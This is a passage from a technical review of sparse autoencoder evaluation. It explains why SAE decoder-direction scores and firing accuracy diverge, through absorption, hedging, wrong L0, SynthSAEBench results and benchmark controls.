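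In an appendix on the earlier results, O'Neill and colleagues explain that their theorem covers every possible sparse code, including the worst case, and requires exact recovery. Rangamani, Nguyen and their colleagues start with an encoder close to the true dictionary, draw the codes from a stated distribution and accept success with high probability. O'Neill and colleagues add that their theorem applies only to single-pass encoders, and that methods that refine their estimate over several passes avoid the rank argument.

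Starting near the true dictionary does not by itself resolve the conflict, because an encoder whose rows are exactly the true directions still fails on some inputs. The conflicting results differ in which inputs they cover and whether they require exact strengths. The earlier theorems show that a good direction does imply good firing when few features are active at once, the features overlap little, and their strengths stay within a limited range. SynthSAEBench is well outside these conditions, but they are sufficient rather than necessary, so this doesn't prove that a single pass must fail there.

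The probes are better evidence on that point. Each one multiplies the activation by a single row and applies a threshold, just as a JumpReLU latent does to decide whether to fire. Their average F1 is 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE on the benchmark. One-pass encoders of the usual form can therefore fire more accurately on these data than the trained SAEs do, so the amortisation gap can't account for the whole shortfall. Training must account for part of it, for instance because L0 is wrong or because one latent absorbs some of another's feature.

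## How does training for sparsity produce wrong firings?

An SAE's training objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, but has no term for whether a latent fires when its feature is present. If a wrong firing pattern reconstructs the activations equally well with fewer latents, or better with the same number, training moves towards that pattern.

David Chanin, who co-wrote SynthSAEBench, has described three such patterns with different co-authors: absorption, hedging and the effects of a wrong L0. They reproduced all three with perpendicular features, which don't interfere with one another. A one-pass encoder with a row for each feature's direction would fire correctly on all this data, so the limits of such encoders can't explain the errors.

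### Absorption

In a toy example, the true features "dog" and "golden retriever" have directions $p = (1, 0)$ and $q = (0, 1)$. Of every 100 inputs, 60 contain neither feature, 30 contain only "dog" and 10 contain both, so "golden retriever" never appears without "dog". Each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present.

Ideally, each feature has its own latent, and both latents fire on the ten inputs that contain both features. But a single latent with decoder direction (1, 1) can reconstruct those inputs by adding both features at once. The "dog" latent then has to stay off, or the reconstruction would contain "dog" twice.

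Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect and proved that an L1 penalty favours it. Their proof uses a number $\delta$ between 0 (no absorption) and 1 (full absorption):

$$e_{\text{parent}} = p - \delta q, \quad e_{\text{child}} = q, \qquad w_{\text{parent}} = p, \quad w_{\text{child}} = q + \delta p .$$

Here $e$ is a latent's encoder row and $w$ its decoder direction. When both features are present, the parent's latent outputs $1 - \delta$ and the child's outputs 1, so the reconstruction is

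$$(1 - \delta)\,p + (q + \delta p) = p + q ,$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. The two outputs add up to $2 - \delta$, however, and the L1 penalty is proportional to that sum. Increasing $\delta$ therefore lowers the loss at no cost in reconstruction, and the minimum is at $\delta = 1$.

| | $\delta = 0$ | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder row of the "dog" latent | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) | (1, −1) |
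| Its output when both features are present | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Decoder direction of the "golden retriever" latent | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Average total output per input | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Precision of the "dog" latent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recall of the "dog" latent | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Strength correlation of the "dog" latent | 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Direction score of the SAE | 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

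Under full absorption, the "dog" latent fires only on inputs with a dog but misses 10 of the 40. Its decoder direction is still exactly $p$, so it contributes the maximum of 1 to the direction score, and checking its direction alone would not reveal the misses. The score falls only because of the "golden retriever" latent, which fires on exactly the right inputs but has a cosine of 0.71 with its feature.

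Absorption can also cause a latent to be paired with the wrong feature. The "golden retriever" latent's direction, (1, 1), is equally close to both features. If it tilted slightly towards $p$, SynthSAEBench's direction rule would score the latent as a detector of dogs, with a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4.

The loss of recall depends on how often the parent appears with a child that absorbs it. In SynthSAEBench, each parent in the hierarchy has four children, and at most one of them can be present at a time. If the parent appeared with a child 80% of the time and every child absorbed it, the parent's latent would have a recall of 0.2 and a precision of 1.

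The proof assumes the child's decoder column can grow longer. Many SAEs fix the column's length at 1, so the child's latent has to output $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$ instead of 1. When both features are present and $\delta = 1$, absorption reduces the total output from 2 to 1.41 rather than to 1, which still lowers the penalty.

Chanin and colleagues tested the argument by training an SAE on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rare features appeared only with the common one, the SAE learned the absorbed solution.

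Absorption was only partial when the parent's strength varied. With both features at strength 1, the child's latent fired at 1.27 and the parent's at 0.22, as the formulas give for $\delta \approx 0.78$ with decoder columns of length 1. When the parent's strength was 0.9, its latent fired at 0.12, and when the strength was 0.75, it didn't fire. F1 at a cut-off of zero doesn't measure this weakening, but the relative strength error does, and it is 0.25 for the "dog" latent in the table's middle column.

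SAEs without an L1 penalty absorb features too. Under BatchTopK, keeping a parent latent off frees a place for another latent, which improves the reconstruction at the same L0. Chanin and colleagues found this absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 features.

In real language models, they used a property that anyone can check, the first letter of a word, to examine Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. One latent looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short". A latent specific to the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a probe had found for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Switching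 it off greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent, switching it off had no significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latent is completely off and one other latent clearly dominates.

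They also suggest looking for absorption by comparing encoder rows with decoder directions. In the example, the cosine between the two falls to 0.71 for the "dog" latent. But they warn that a mismatch can have other causes, including the harmless one described earlier, in which an encoder row leans away from overlapping features.

### Hedging in narrow SAEs

Absorption requires a latent for both the parent and the child. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied SAEs with too few latents for that. The simplest had one latent, trained on data with two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each with strength 1. The latent tracked $f_1$, but its directions also included some of $f_2$ whenever the two features were correlated.

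A short calculation explains why. Suppose the latent outputs 1 when $f_1$ is present and 0 otherwise. The squared error is smallest when the reconstruction contains, along $f_2$, the average amount of $f_2$ in each of the two cases. The decoder bias supplies the average for inputs without $f_1$, and the latent's decoder direction supplies the difference:

$$\gamma = P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{no } f_1) .$$

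The table compares this prediction with the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues trained.

| Relation between the features | $P(f_2 \mid f_1)$ | $P(f_2 \mid \text{no } f_1)$ | Predicted $\gamma$ | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Latent correct; the decoder bias contains 0.2 of $f_2$ |
| $f_2$ appears only with $f_1$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Positive share of $f_2$, about a quarter of the share of $f_1$ |
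| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Positive share of $f_2$ under a weak L1 penalty, none under a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative share of $f_2$ |

The predicted sign is right in every row where the features are correlated. The prediction of 0.2 in the second row is slightly low because it is calculated with the latent's output fixed. The trained encoder also picked up about as much of $f_2$ as the decoder did, and allowing for this raises the best share to about 0.25.

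Hedging's effect on the firing scores depends on how $f_1$ and $f_2$ are correlated. If $f_2$ appears only with $f_1$, the share of $f_2$ in the encoder can't cause a false firing. Precision and recall stay at 1, and the strength correlation is still about 0.99, although the latent's output is about 25% higher when $f_2$ is present. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't remove the $f_2$ share, because that share doesn't make the latent fire more often.

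If the features are positively correlated, $f_2$ also appears alone (on 7.5% of inputs in this experiment) and gives the latent a positive raw score. Without a bias or threshold to suppress that score, the latent fires on all of those inputs, and its precision drops from 1 to 0.77 while its recall stays at 1. A strong L1 penalty discourages these extra firings, so they disappear in the third row.

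A negative share of $f_2$ lowers the latent's output when both features are present. With a share of −0.1, the latent would miss $f_1$ only if $f_2$ were about ten times as strong. Smaller negative contributions from many features could add up to the same effect.

Hedging lowers the direction score, but a single leak barely changes it. A latent that includes a share $\gamma$ of one other feature has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1 + \gamma^2}$ with its own feature, or 0.97 for a share of 0.25. A hundred perpendicular leaks of 0.1 each would lower the cosine to 0.71. On SynthSAEBench, most features have no latent, so many features could leak into each latent.

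Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in real models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, continuing training, and measuring how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, beyond what random directions would give. On Gemma-2-2b, the shift was much larger for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than for wider ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the widest they tried.

Hedging and absorption push the parent's encoder row in opposite directions, since hedging adds some of the child's direction and absorption subtracts it. The matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and three co-authors proposed in 2025 as a remedy for absorption, trains nested groups of latents. Each group must reconstruct the activation alone, so a parent latent in the smallest group can't rely on its children's latents. But the small groups are narrow SAEs, so they hedge. Chanin and colleagues gave the inner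 groups less weight in the loss so that the two errors would partly cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 produced an almost perfect SAE. On Gemma-2-2b, moderately reducing the weight beat both the ordinary and the matryoshka SAE on most of the benchmarks they used, though they don't expect a single weight to suit every feature.

### Wrong L0

A wrong L0 limits the firing scores before training has any say. Each correct firing counts once among the SAE's firings and once among the appearances of features, so if every latent tracks a different feature,

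$$\text{pooled precision} \times \text{SAE's L0} = \text{pooled recall} \times \text{true L0} .$$

The true L0 here counts only features that have a latent. In the three-feature example with its JumpReLU threshold of 0.9, precision times L0 equals recall times true L0 as 5/6 × 1.2 = 1 × 1. With TopK and *k* = 2, the same encoder fires two latents on every input except the empty one, because interference fills any top-two places that the present features don't need. The L0 rises to 1.6, precision drops to 1/2, and recall drops to 4/5.

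An SAE whose L0 is too low can't fire a latent for every active feature, which limits recall, and one whose L0 is too high must fire some latents wrongly, which limits precision. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained BatchTopK SAEs on 50 perpendicular features, with about 11 active on an average input. With an L0 of 5, pooled recall can be at most 5/11, or 0.45. If an SAE actually fires 18 latents per input, its pooled precision can be at most 11/18, or 0.61. They compared decoder directions and reconstruction error in these toy experiments but didn't report precision or recall.

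Their results show that a wrong L0 also changes what the latents represent. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every feature exactly. At 5, every latent mixed in other features, and the latents for common features were the worst affected. At 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct.

Mixing features at low L0 lowers the reconstruction error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give an example with two perpendicular features of strength 1, where 40% of inputs contain only $f_1$, 40% contain both, and the SAE can fire only one latent. With correct directions, the SAE reconstructs one feature on the inputs with both and leaves an error of 1, for an average of 0.4. If the first latent's direction is instead a mixture of 0.6 parts $f_1$ and 0.4 parts $f_2$, the error is 0.31 on inputs with only $f_1$ and 0.08 on inputs with both, for an average of 0.15. The tilted latent still fires exactly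 when $f_1$ is present. The latent for $f_2$ never fires, because it scores 1 when both features are present and the tilted latent scores 1.39, so $f_2$ has a recall of 0.

The 50-feature data showed the same incentive. At an L0 of 5, an SAE with the planted directions had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained SAE learned the wrong directions and had an error of 2.73. Researchers who rank SAEs by reconstruction at a given L0 would therefore reject the SAE with the correct directions.

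Training an SAE with an L0 even slightly below the true value can mix correlated features in its latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five features with a true L0 of 2, started an SAE at the correct solution, and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, and the latents for those four each acquired a positive component of its direction. The component was negative when the correlation was negative, and there was none without correlation.

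These signs fit the hedging formula better than they fit the paper's theorem. According to the theorem, the correct directions aren't a local minimum of the error if some inputs have more features present than the number of latents the SAE can fire. But the proof assumes an SAE without biases, and the gradient it derives always pushes towards a positive mixture, because it depends on the product of two positive strengths. A decoder bias probably accounts for the difference. It can supply the average of whatever the latents leave out, so mixing helps only when the features are correlated.

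An L0 that is too high doesn't create the same pressure to learn wrong directions, because a correct SAE can already reconstruct toy data with perpendicular features perfectly without using every latent it is allowed. This may be why errors from a high L0 were easier to undo. SAEs whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 during training still learned the correct features, but those whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 kept many wrong ones.

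In these toys, the direction score would reveal a wrong L0 more readily than it reveals absorption, because a wrong L0 changes the decoder directions of many latents at once. In the five-feature toy, the decoder directions lost most of their resemblance to the planted features below an L0 of 1.7. For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the mean absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions, which rises when many latents share a component. In the toys, this mean was lowest at the true L0. It can rule out an L0 that is clearly too low, but they caution that its minimum can be too broad to identify the best value.

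### Later evidence

SynthSAEBench offers some support on a larger scale. As L0 rises, SAEs on the benchmark gain recall and lose precision, as the identity for pooled scores suggests. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the correlation between planted features, explained variance rose and F1 fell slightly, the combination expected from hedging. But the benchmark combines hierarchy, correlation, overlapping directions and too few latents, so its main scores don't show how much each contributes to the gap between the SAEs and the probes.

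Chanin is the first author of the benchmark and of all three papers, so this isn't independent confirmation. *Sparse but Wrong* does cite two 2025 papers led by other researchers, Kantamneni and Bussmann, which found that SAEs with low L0 perform worse on downstream tasks. Those papers support the claim that low L0 is harmful, but not any particular mechanism. Chanin left the standard absorption metric for real models out of his 2026 review of SAE benchmarks because it diagnoses one specific fault rather than overall quality.

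The papers also give different values for the best L0 in Gemma-2-2b. In *A is for Absorption*, the Gemma Scope latents that best detected first letters came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the model's first half and 50 to 100 in the second, though the best value varied by letter. *Sparse but Wrong* puts the right value at around 200 for the layers it tested and concludes that most public SAEs, many with an L0 below 100, are too sparse. Its evidence includes probes that combine several latents, 16 in some tests. Such probes don't penalise latents for firing too often, whereas the first-letter test scored one latent at a time. An L0 of 200 may therefore be best for the probes but too high for someone who reads the active latents as a list of the features present.

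## What did tests that scored both directions and firing find?

Few reports score both an SAE's directions and its firing on the same planted data. The table lists the main reports that scored either, though it is probably incomplete. It includes one paper not mentioned earlier, *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026), a theory paper that also trains SAEs on planted data.

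| Report | What it does with directions | How it scores firing or strength |
|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | Counts planted features with a close decoder direction | Doesn't |
| *Sparse but Wrong* | Compares decoder and planted directions | Doesn't |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues | Pairs latents with features | Per-input precision and recall, strength correlation |
| *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* | Pairs latents with features | Support recovery |
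| O'Neill and colleagues | Correlates learned and planted directions | Strength correlation |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Direction score | Precision, recall and F1 |
| Chanin | Direction score | F1 |

The last two reports come closest to answering the question, because they give both a direction score and an F1 score for each of many SAEs. They are not independent, though, because Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks uses the SynthSAEBench data that he and Garriga-Alonso created.

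### Five SAE designs on SynthSAEBench

SynthSAEBench has 16,384 planted features. Of these, 10,880 are arranged in 128 trees, each with three levels below its root, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. The remaining 5,504 features are not in any tree.

All the features are also weakly correlated. For each input, the generator draws a number from a bell curve for each feature and switches the feature on if the number exceeds a threshold set to give that feature the right frequency. The numbers share 25 random factors, so some features tend to switch on together.

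Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs on these data: a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, a matryoshka version of BatchTopK, and matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time. They gave each SAE 4,096 latents and 200 million training activations, varied L0 from 15 to 45, and used five random starts for each. For the L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, a controller automatically adjusted the sparsity penalty during training until L0 reached its target, so the designs can be compared at equal L0.

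No SAE fired accurately for all its features at any L0. The matryoshka SAE did best, with a peak mean F1 of about 0.88. Recall rose with L0, while precision fell. JumpReLU and BatchTopK had nearly identical F1 at L0 values of 20 and 25. The matryoshka SAE also had the best direction score, although it reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit reconstructed them best but did badly on both F1 and direction.

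The same design therefore scored best on both directions and firing, while a different design scored best on reconstruction. This held when the researchers changed the strength of the correlations, the frequency of the features and the depth of the trees.

The two scores are further apart in absolute terms. In Chanin's audit, which trained the same five designs, direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. At a cosine of 0.79, the component of a latent's decoder direction perpendicular to its feature's direction is almost 80% as long as the component along it. One-to-one pairing may exaggerate the error, since two latents that track the same feature can't both be paired with it. Even so, the SAEs with the best F1 evidently fire at mostly the right times while their decoder directions are quite inaccurate. Latent 3 in the three-feature example has the opposite fault, since its direction is perfect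 but half its firings are wrong.

### What the linear probes imply

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the SAEs with logistic-regression probes, which had mean scores of 0.974 for F1, 0.980 for precision and 0.968 for recall. An average input contains about 25 of the 4,096 features the probes covered. If these averages held for every feature, the probes would detect about 24 of the 25 and wrongly report about one extra feature for every two inputs. An SAE with precision and recall of 0.88 would detect 22 and wrongly report three others.

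Each probe decides whether its feature is active in the same way a JumpReLU latent does, so the 4,096 probes would form a one-pass encoder for an SAE of this size with the same accuracy. Much of the SAEs' shortfall must therefore come from training.

The comparison favours the probes in several ways, however.

| | Linear probes | SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| What training optimises | Classifying one feature | Reconstructing the activation with few latents |
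| Correct labels during training | Yes | No |
| Cut-off for firing | Tuned for each feature to maximise F1 | Any output above zero |
| Features scored | The 4,096 most frequent | The feature nearest to each latent |
| Mean F1 | 0.974 | At most about 0.88 |

The most important difference is that the probes are trained with labels. Each probe has two million activations marked as containing its feature or not, while an SAE has to discover which features exist from unlabelled activations. The probes show what an encoder of this form can do, but not whether any method could find such an encoder without labels.

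Thresholds account for an unknown part of the gap. For each probe, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried 499 thresholds on 200,000 activations, kept the one with the highest F1, and then scored the probe on separate test data. Nobody tuned the SAEs' thresholds this way. Doing so, with the encoder rows unchanged, would show how much of the gap comes from thresholds alone.

The choice of features could also widen the gap. A latent paired with a feature outside the 4,096 most frequent has a harder task than any of the probes, because the same false-alarm rate lowers precision more when the feature is rare.

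Still, these advantages probably don't explain everything. The best SAE does only about as well as the earlier rough estimate of F1, about 0.9, for latents that read directly along their own features' directions.

Training could cause wrong firing in two ways. An SAE might fail to reach the best solution of its own objective, or an encoder that fires wrongly might score better on that objective. The toy experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* support the second explanation, since an SAE with the planted directions had higher reconstruction error than the trained one. The same could happen on SynthSAEBench, where 4,096 latents have to reconstruct activations made from four times as many features. One test would be to initialize an SAE with the probes' rows and the planted directions, then train it further. If F1 fell while reconstruction improved, the objective would be the cause.

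Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is how SAEs are designed and trained, since the planted features are straight directions by construction. That conclusion is sound for SynthSAEBench, but SAEs on language models may fail for a different reason, because features there might not be straight directions.

### More variable strengths

In one experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave every feature the same standard deviation of strength and raised it from 0.5 to 10, with L0 fixed at 25. The direction score rose and F1 fell for every SAE.

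They attribute this to variable strengths, which make a feature's direction stand out but also produce weak appearances that look like interference. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* likewise finds that reliably recovering which features are active requires strengths large enough to stand out from interference and noise.

The numbers bear this out. Take a feature with a mean strength of 4.5:

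| | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Appearances with strength below 3 | 0.1% | 38% |
| Appearances with strength exactly 0 | Almost none | 18% |
| Typical interference from other features | 1 | About 1.4 |

Before accounting for interference, a threshold of 3 misses almost none of the feature's appearances in the first case and more than a third in the second. Lowering the threshold in the second case would cause more false firings, because interference is also larger there.

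The decoder benefits from the same change. A feature at strength 15 contributes 225 to the squared length of the activation, compared with about 20 at strength 4.5. Because reconstruction error is also squared, strong appearances influence training the most, and they show the feature's direction most clearly. An SAE can therefore get a high direction score by learning from the strong appearances, however it handles the weak ones.

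Part of the drop in F1 may be an artefact of how the benchmark defines presence. The generator first decides that a feature is present, then draws its strength from a normal distribution and replaces negative draws with zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count a feature as present based on the first step alone. At a standard deviation of 10, about a third of these "present" features have a strength of zero and contribute nothing to the activation. If the scoring follows this definition exactly, recall can't exceed about 0.67 there, and F1 can't exceed about 0.8, for any encoder. Counting only features with a strength above zero would fix this, but some features would still appear weakly, so F1 would probably still fall.

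The plain L1 SAE had the best direction score of the five designs when strengths varied most, although it did poorly in most other comparisons. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why. Ranking the designs by direction alone on such data would favor the L1 SAE, but there is no evidence that it fires better.

### Directions stay good while firing gets worse

In his audit, Chanin plotted both scores against L0 for 35 SAEs, covering the five designs at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. As L0 increased, the direction score rose slightly or levelled off, staying above 0.55, while F1 fell steadily for four of the five designs. For the matryoshka SAE, F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30, close to the 25 tracked features present on an average input.

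The audit's main text describes most designs as having a clear best L0 for F1. For the four designs whose F1 only fell as L0 rose, the best L0 must be at or below 15, the lowest value Chanin tried. This is surprising, because an SAE that fires 15 latents can't cover 25 features. One possible reason is that F1 here is a mean over latents. A few common features account for a large share of the missing firings, so an SAE could miss many of their appearances with little effect on its mean F1.

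At an L0 of 45, each input has at least 20 wrong firings if every latent tracks a different feature, because only about 25 of the tracked features are present. Someone choosing L0 by the direction score would have no reason to avoid this. Shi and colleagues also note in their survey that the direction and firing scores are best at different L0 values.

Chanin attributes the direction score's stability to its tolerance of excess firing as long as the encoder can still distinguish the feature from noise. But the score, as he defines it, doesn't involve the encoder. A simpler explanation is that extra firings put little pressure on the decoder to change. The toy experiments with perpendicular features fit this explanation, since an L0 that was too high damaged directions less than one that was too low.

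### Which of the two scores do ordinary benchmarks follow?

Researchers who study language models can't compute either score, so they rely on benchmarks that don't need planted features. To test three of these benchmarks, Chanin built artificial versions on SynthSAEBench and compared their rankings of the 35 SAEs with the rankings by direction score and by F1.

Sparse probing trains a classifier to detect a property using only the *k* most informative latents. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two scores put the SAEs in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

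| Property to detect | Latents the probe may use | Correlation with direction score | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature that the SAE should track | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| | 4 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| A combination of features, only some of which the SAE should track | 1 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| | 4 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| | 16 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

Probing results follow the direction score more closely than they follow F1 in every row. This is surprising because the probe reads only the latents' outputs, which come from the encoder, while the direction score uses only the decoder. Chanin attributes this to the probe learning its own threshold for each latent, so it doesn't penalise excess firing as F1 with a threshold of zero does.

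Probing therefore doesn't measure directions. The direction score ignores all firing, so neither score falls when a higher L0 makes latents fire too often. Because the 35 SAEs differ mainly in L0 and design, much of the correlation between the two scores could come from their shared failure to detect this excess firing.

The accuracies also vary very little, which the correlation doesn't show. With 16 latents, probes for single features were more than 99% accurate on almost every trained SAE, while the SAEs' direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A difference in the third decimal place of accuracy can therefore determine the ranking.

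Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the data, with five SAEs for each. For single features and 16 latents, the correlation with the direction score was between 0.9 and 1 on two variants and 0 on the third, where features appeared half as often. He attributes the 0 to the direction score, which did not rise or fall consistently with L0 on that variant, but five SAEs are too few to be sure.

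The other two benchmarks switch latents off and measure the effect on probes. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether switching off the latents for one concept damages the probe for that concept without damaging the probes for related ones. At its standard setting, it had almost no correlation with the direction score (−0.03) and a strongly negative one with F1 (−0.69), so SAEs that fired more accurately tended to score worse. Spurious correlation removal tests whether switching off latents can remove a bias from a probe. It correlated positively with both scores at its standard setting, but a perfect SAE, with exact directions and outputs, scored lower on it than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

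### A shuffled decoder on a real model

Language models have no planted features to check direction and firing against, but an experimenter can deliberately break the link between the two and see which benchmarks detect it. Chanin took a JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope with 16,384 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, and shuffled its decoder columns, as in the three-latent example. He also built an SAE with random weights and a threshold that gave it the same L0, about 125. The scores are averages over three runs.

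| Benchmark | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing with more datasets (sae-probes) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

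In automated interpretation, one language model describes what the texts on which a latent fires have in common, and another uses the description to predict where else the latent will fire. Automated interpretation and both kinds of probing don't use the decoder, so shuffling it did not change any of the three scores.

RAVEL tests whether changing latents can edit one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, without changing other facts about it. This requires the latents to fire at the right times and add the right directions. The shuffle lowered the SAE's RAVEL score to the level of the random SAE, so it removed all the information RAVEL had detected.

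Spurious correlation removal fell to zero as well. The evidence that targeted probe perturbation detected the shuffle is less clear than Chanin claims. The original SAE scored 0.046 with a standard deviation of 0.029 over the three runs, so the fall to 0.004 is only about one and a half standard deviations.

Of the six benchmarks, those for probing and automated interpretation score a latent only by its firings, as F1 with activity pairing does on planted data. The other three also depend on the decoder, as F1 with direction pairing does.

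The random SAE's automated-interpretation score was 0.694, not far below the trained SAE's 0.790, although nobody had trained the random SAE's latents to detect anything. This is a reason for caution about the encoder-only benchmarks. Latents can score well on them by firing predictably, and a random direction in a language model's activations can do that. Without planted features, we can't know how much of the trained SAE's lead comes from firing on the model's own features.

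Chanin ran this control on a single SAE and with fewer datasets than the standard settings use. Neither choice changes the shuffle's effect on the three encoder-only benchmarks, because they never use the decoder.

### Latents that stay silent when their feature is alone

A small 2026 test, reported in an unreviewed forum post, checked for the failure that direction scores should miss most easily. The researcher rebuilt the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, trained L1 and TopK SAEs on the networks' activations with three random starts per setting, and found the latent that best matched each well-represented feature. He then ran the network on inputs that contained only that feature.

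In a deliberately weak SAE, 22 features had a matching latent, but 17 of those latents never fired on these inputs. One of the 17 had a cosine of 0.92 with its feature, above the 0.90 that the author took as the usual standard for calling a feature recovered. Two of 22 matching latents never fired in the best SAE he tried, a TopK model with an L0 of 4.

An input with one feature is the easiest case for a latent because no other feature interferes, so the raw score is just the signal plus the bias. If the latent stays silent, its encoder row has too small a dot product with its feature's direction, its bias is too negative, its threshold is too high, or, in a TopK SAE, too many other latents score higher. None of these faults affects the decoder's cosine with the feature. For example, a latent with a decoder cosine of 0.92, an encoder dot product of 0.5 and a bias of −0.6 doesn't fire when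 its feature appears alone at strength 1, but it does fire if another feature adds more than 0.1 to the score.

The test is too small to show how often this happens. It covers 22 features in toy networks, the largest number comes from a deliberately weak SAE, and a few changes in training could move the result a lot. A silent latent also doesn't prove that the SAE missed the feature, because another latent may have fired instead, as in absorption. But the test shows that the failure occurs in trained SAEs, and that a cosine threshold of 0.9 doesn't rule it out.

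### What a recovery rate of 7 to 9% says about firing

Korznikov and colleagues scored only directions, counting a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it. They trained SAEs of four designs on their data, which had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, both chosen to match the data.

On data where all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none of them, while TopK recovered 99.9%. On data where frequencies varied, from about 6% of inputs down to about 3 in a million, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. All four reconstructed about 71% of the variance. The widely quoted figure of 7 to 9% therefore applies only to those three designs on the data with varied frequencies.

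A low recovery rate in a well-trained decoder means that some of the latents' outputs are wrong. Training pushes the decoder towards the one that best reconstructs the activations from those outputs. If every latent's output equalled its feature's true strength on every input, that decoder would consist of exactly the planted directions. A low recovery rate doesn't show which outputs are wrong, or whether the latents fire at the wrong times or only with the wrong strengths.

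The count also gives every feature the same weight, however often it appears, and the recovered features were almost all among the most common. With the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 7 to 9% of features account for about 50 to 60% of all appearances, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. If the latents for the recovered features fired correctly, a score averaged over inputs could be fairly high for all four designs. Korznikov and colleagues would still be right that most features went undiscovered, but the active latents on a typical input would give a reader a much more complete picture than "7 to 9%" suggests.

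Recovering the true directions also doesn't guarantee correct firing. TopK had the best direction result in any of these studies, 99.9% on the equally common features, but its firing was probably poor. By Barin-Pacela and colleagues' rule of thumb, even a solver that knows the true directions needs about 200 dimensions to identify 20 active features out of 3,200, and these data have 100.

By a rough calculation, only about a third of the firings would be correct, even with perfect directions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by 0.1, so the 20 features present cause interference with a spread of about 0.48 in every latent's raw score, while a feature's own signal is about 1. Among the 3,180 latents whose features are absent, about 13 score high enough to take one of the 20 places, which leaves room for only about 7 of the latents that should fire. Leaning the encoder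 rows away from common features wouldn't help much, because all the features are equally common and point in random directions.

The decoder can be so much better than the encoder because its directions are learned from the whole training set. Interference varies between inputs, so its effect on a decoder direction largely averages out over millions of them. The encoder determines which latents fire using a single activation, so the interference can't average out.

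Korznikov and colleagues also trained the four designs on SynthSAEBench and measured the average cosine between planted features and their closest decoder directions. Their ranking contradicts the benchmark's own. The matryoshka SAE came last, with 0.31 at an L0 of 20, and TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include, came first with 0.64. The two papers used different scores and training settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their matryoshka SAEs a modified loss that revives dead latents, which improved them most at low L0. Without an F1 for Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs, we can't tell whether the papers also disagree about firing.

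All four designs had better directions at an L0 of 100 than at 20, and TopK's score rose to 0.83. An average SynthSAEBench input has only 34 features present, so if each latent tracks a different feature, at least 66 of the 100 firings on that input are wrong.

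## Does a stronger encoder fire more accurately?

An ordinary SAE computes every latent's output in one pass, so it can't lower one latent's output when another latent already accounts for the evidence. Researchers have tried several encoders without this limit. Some add layers, and others search on each input for the combination of latents that best reconstructs the activation.

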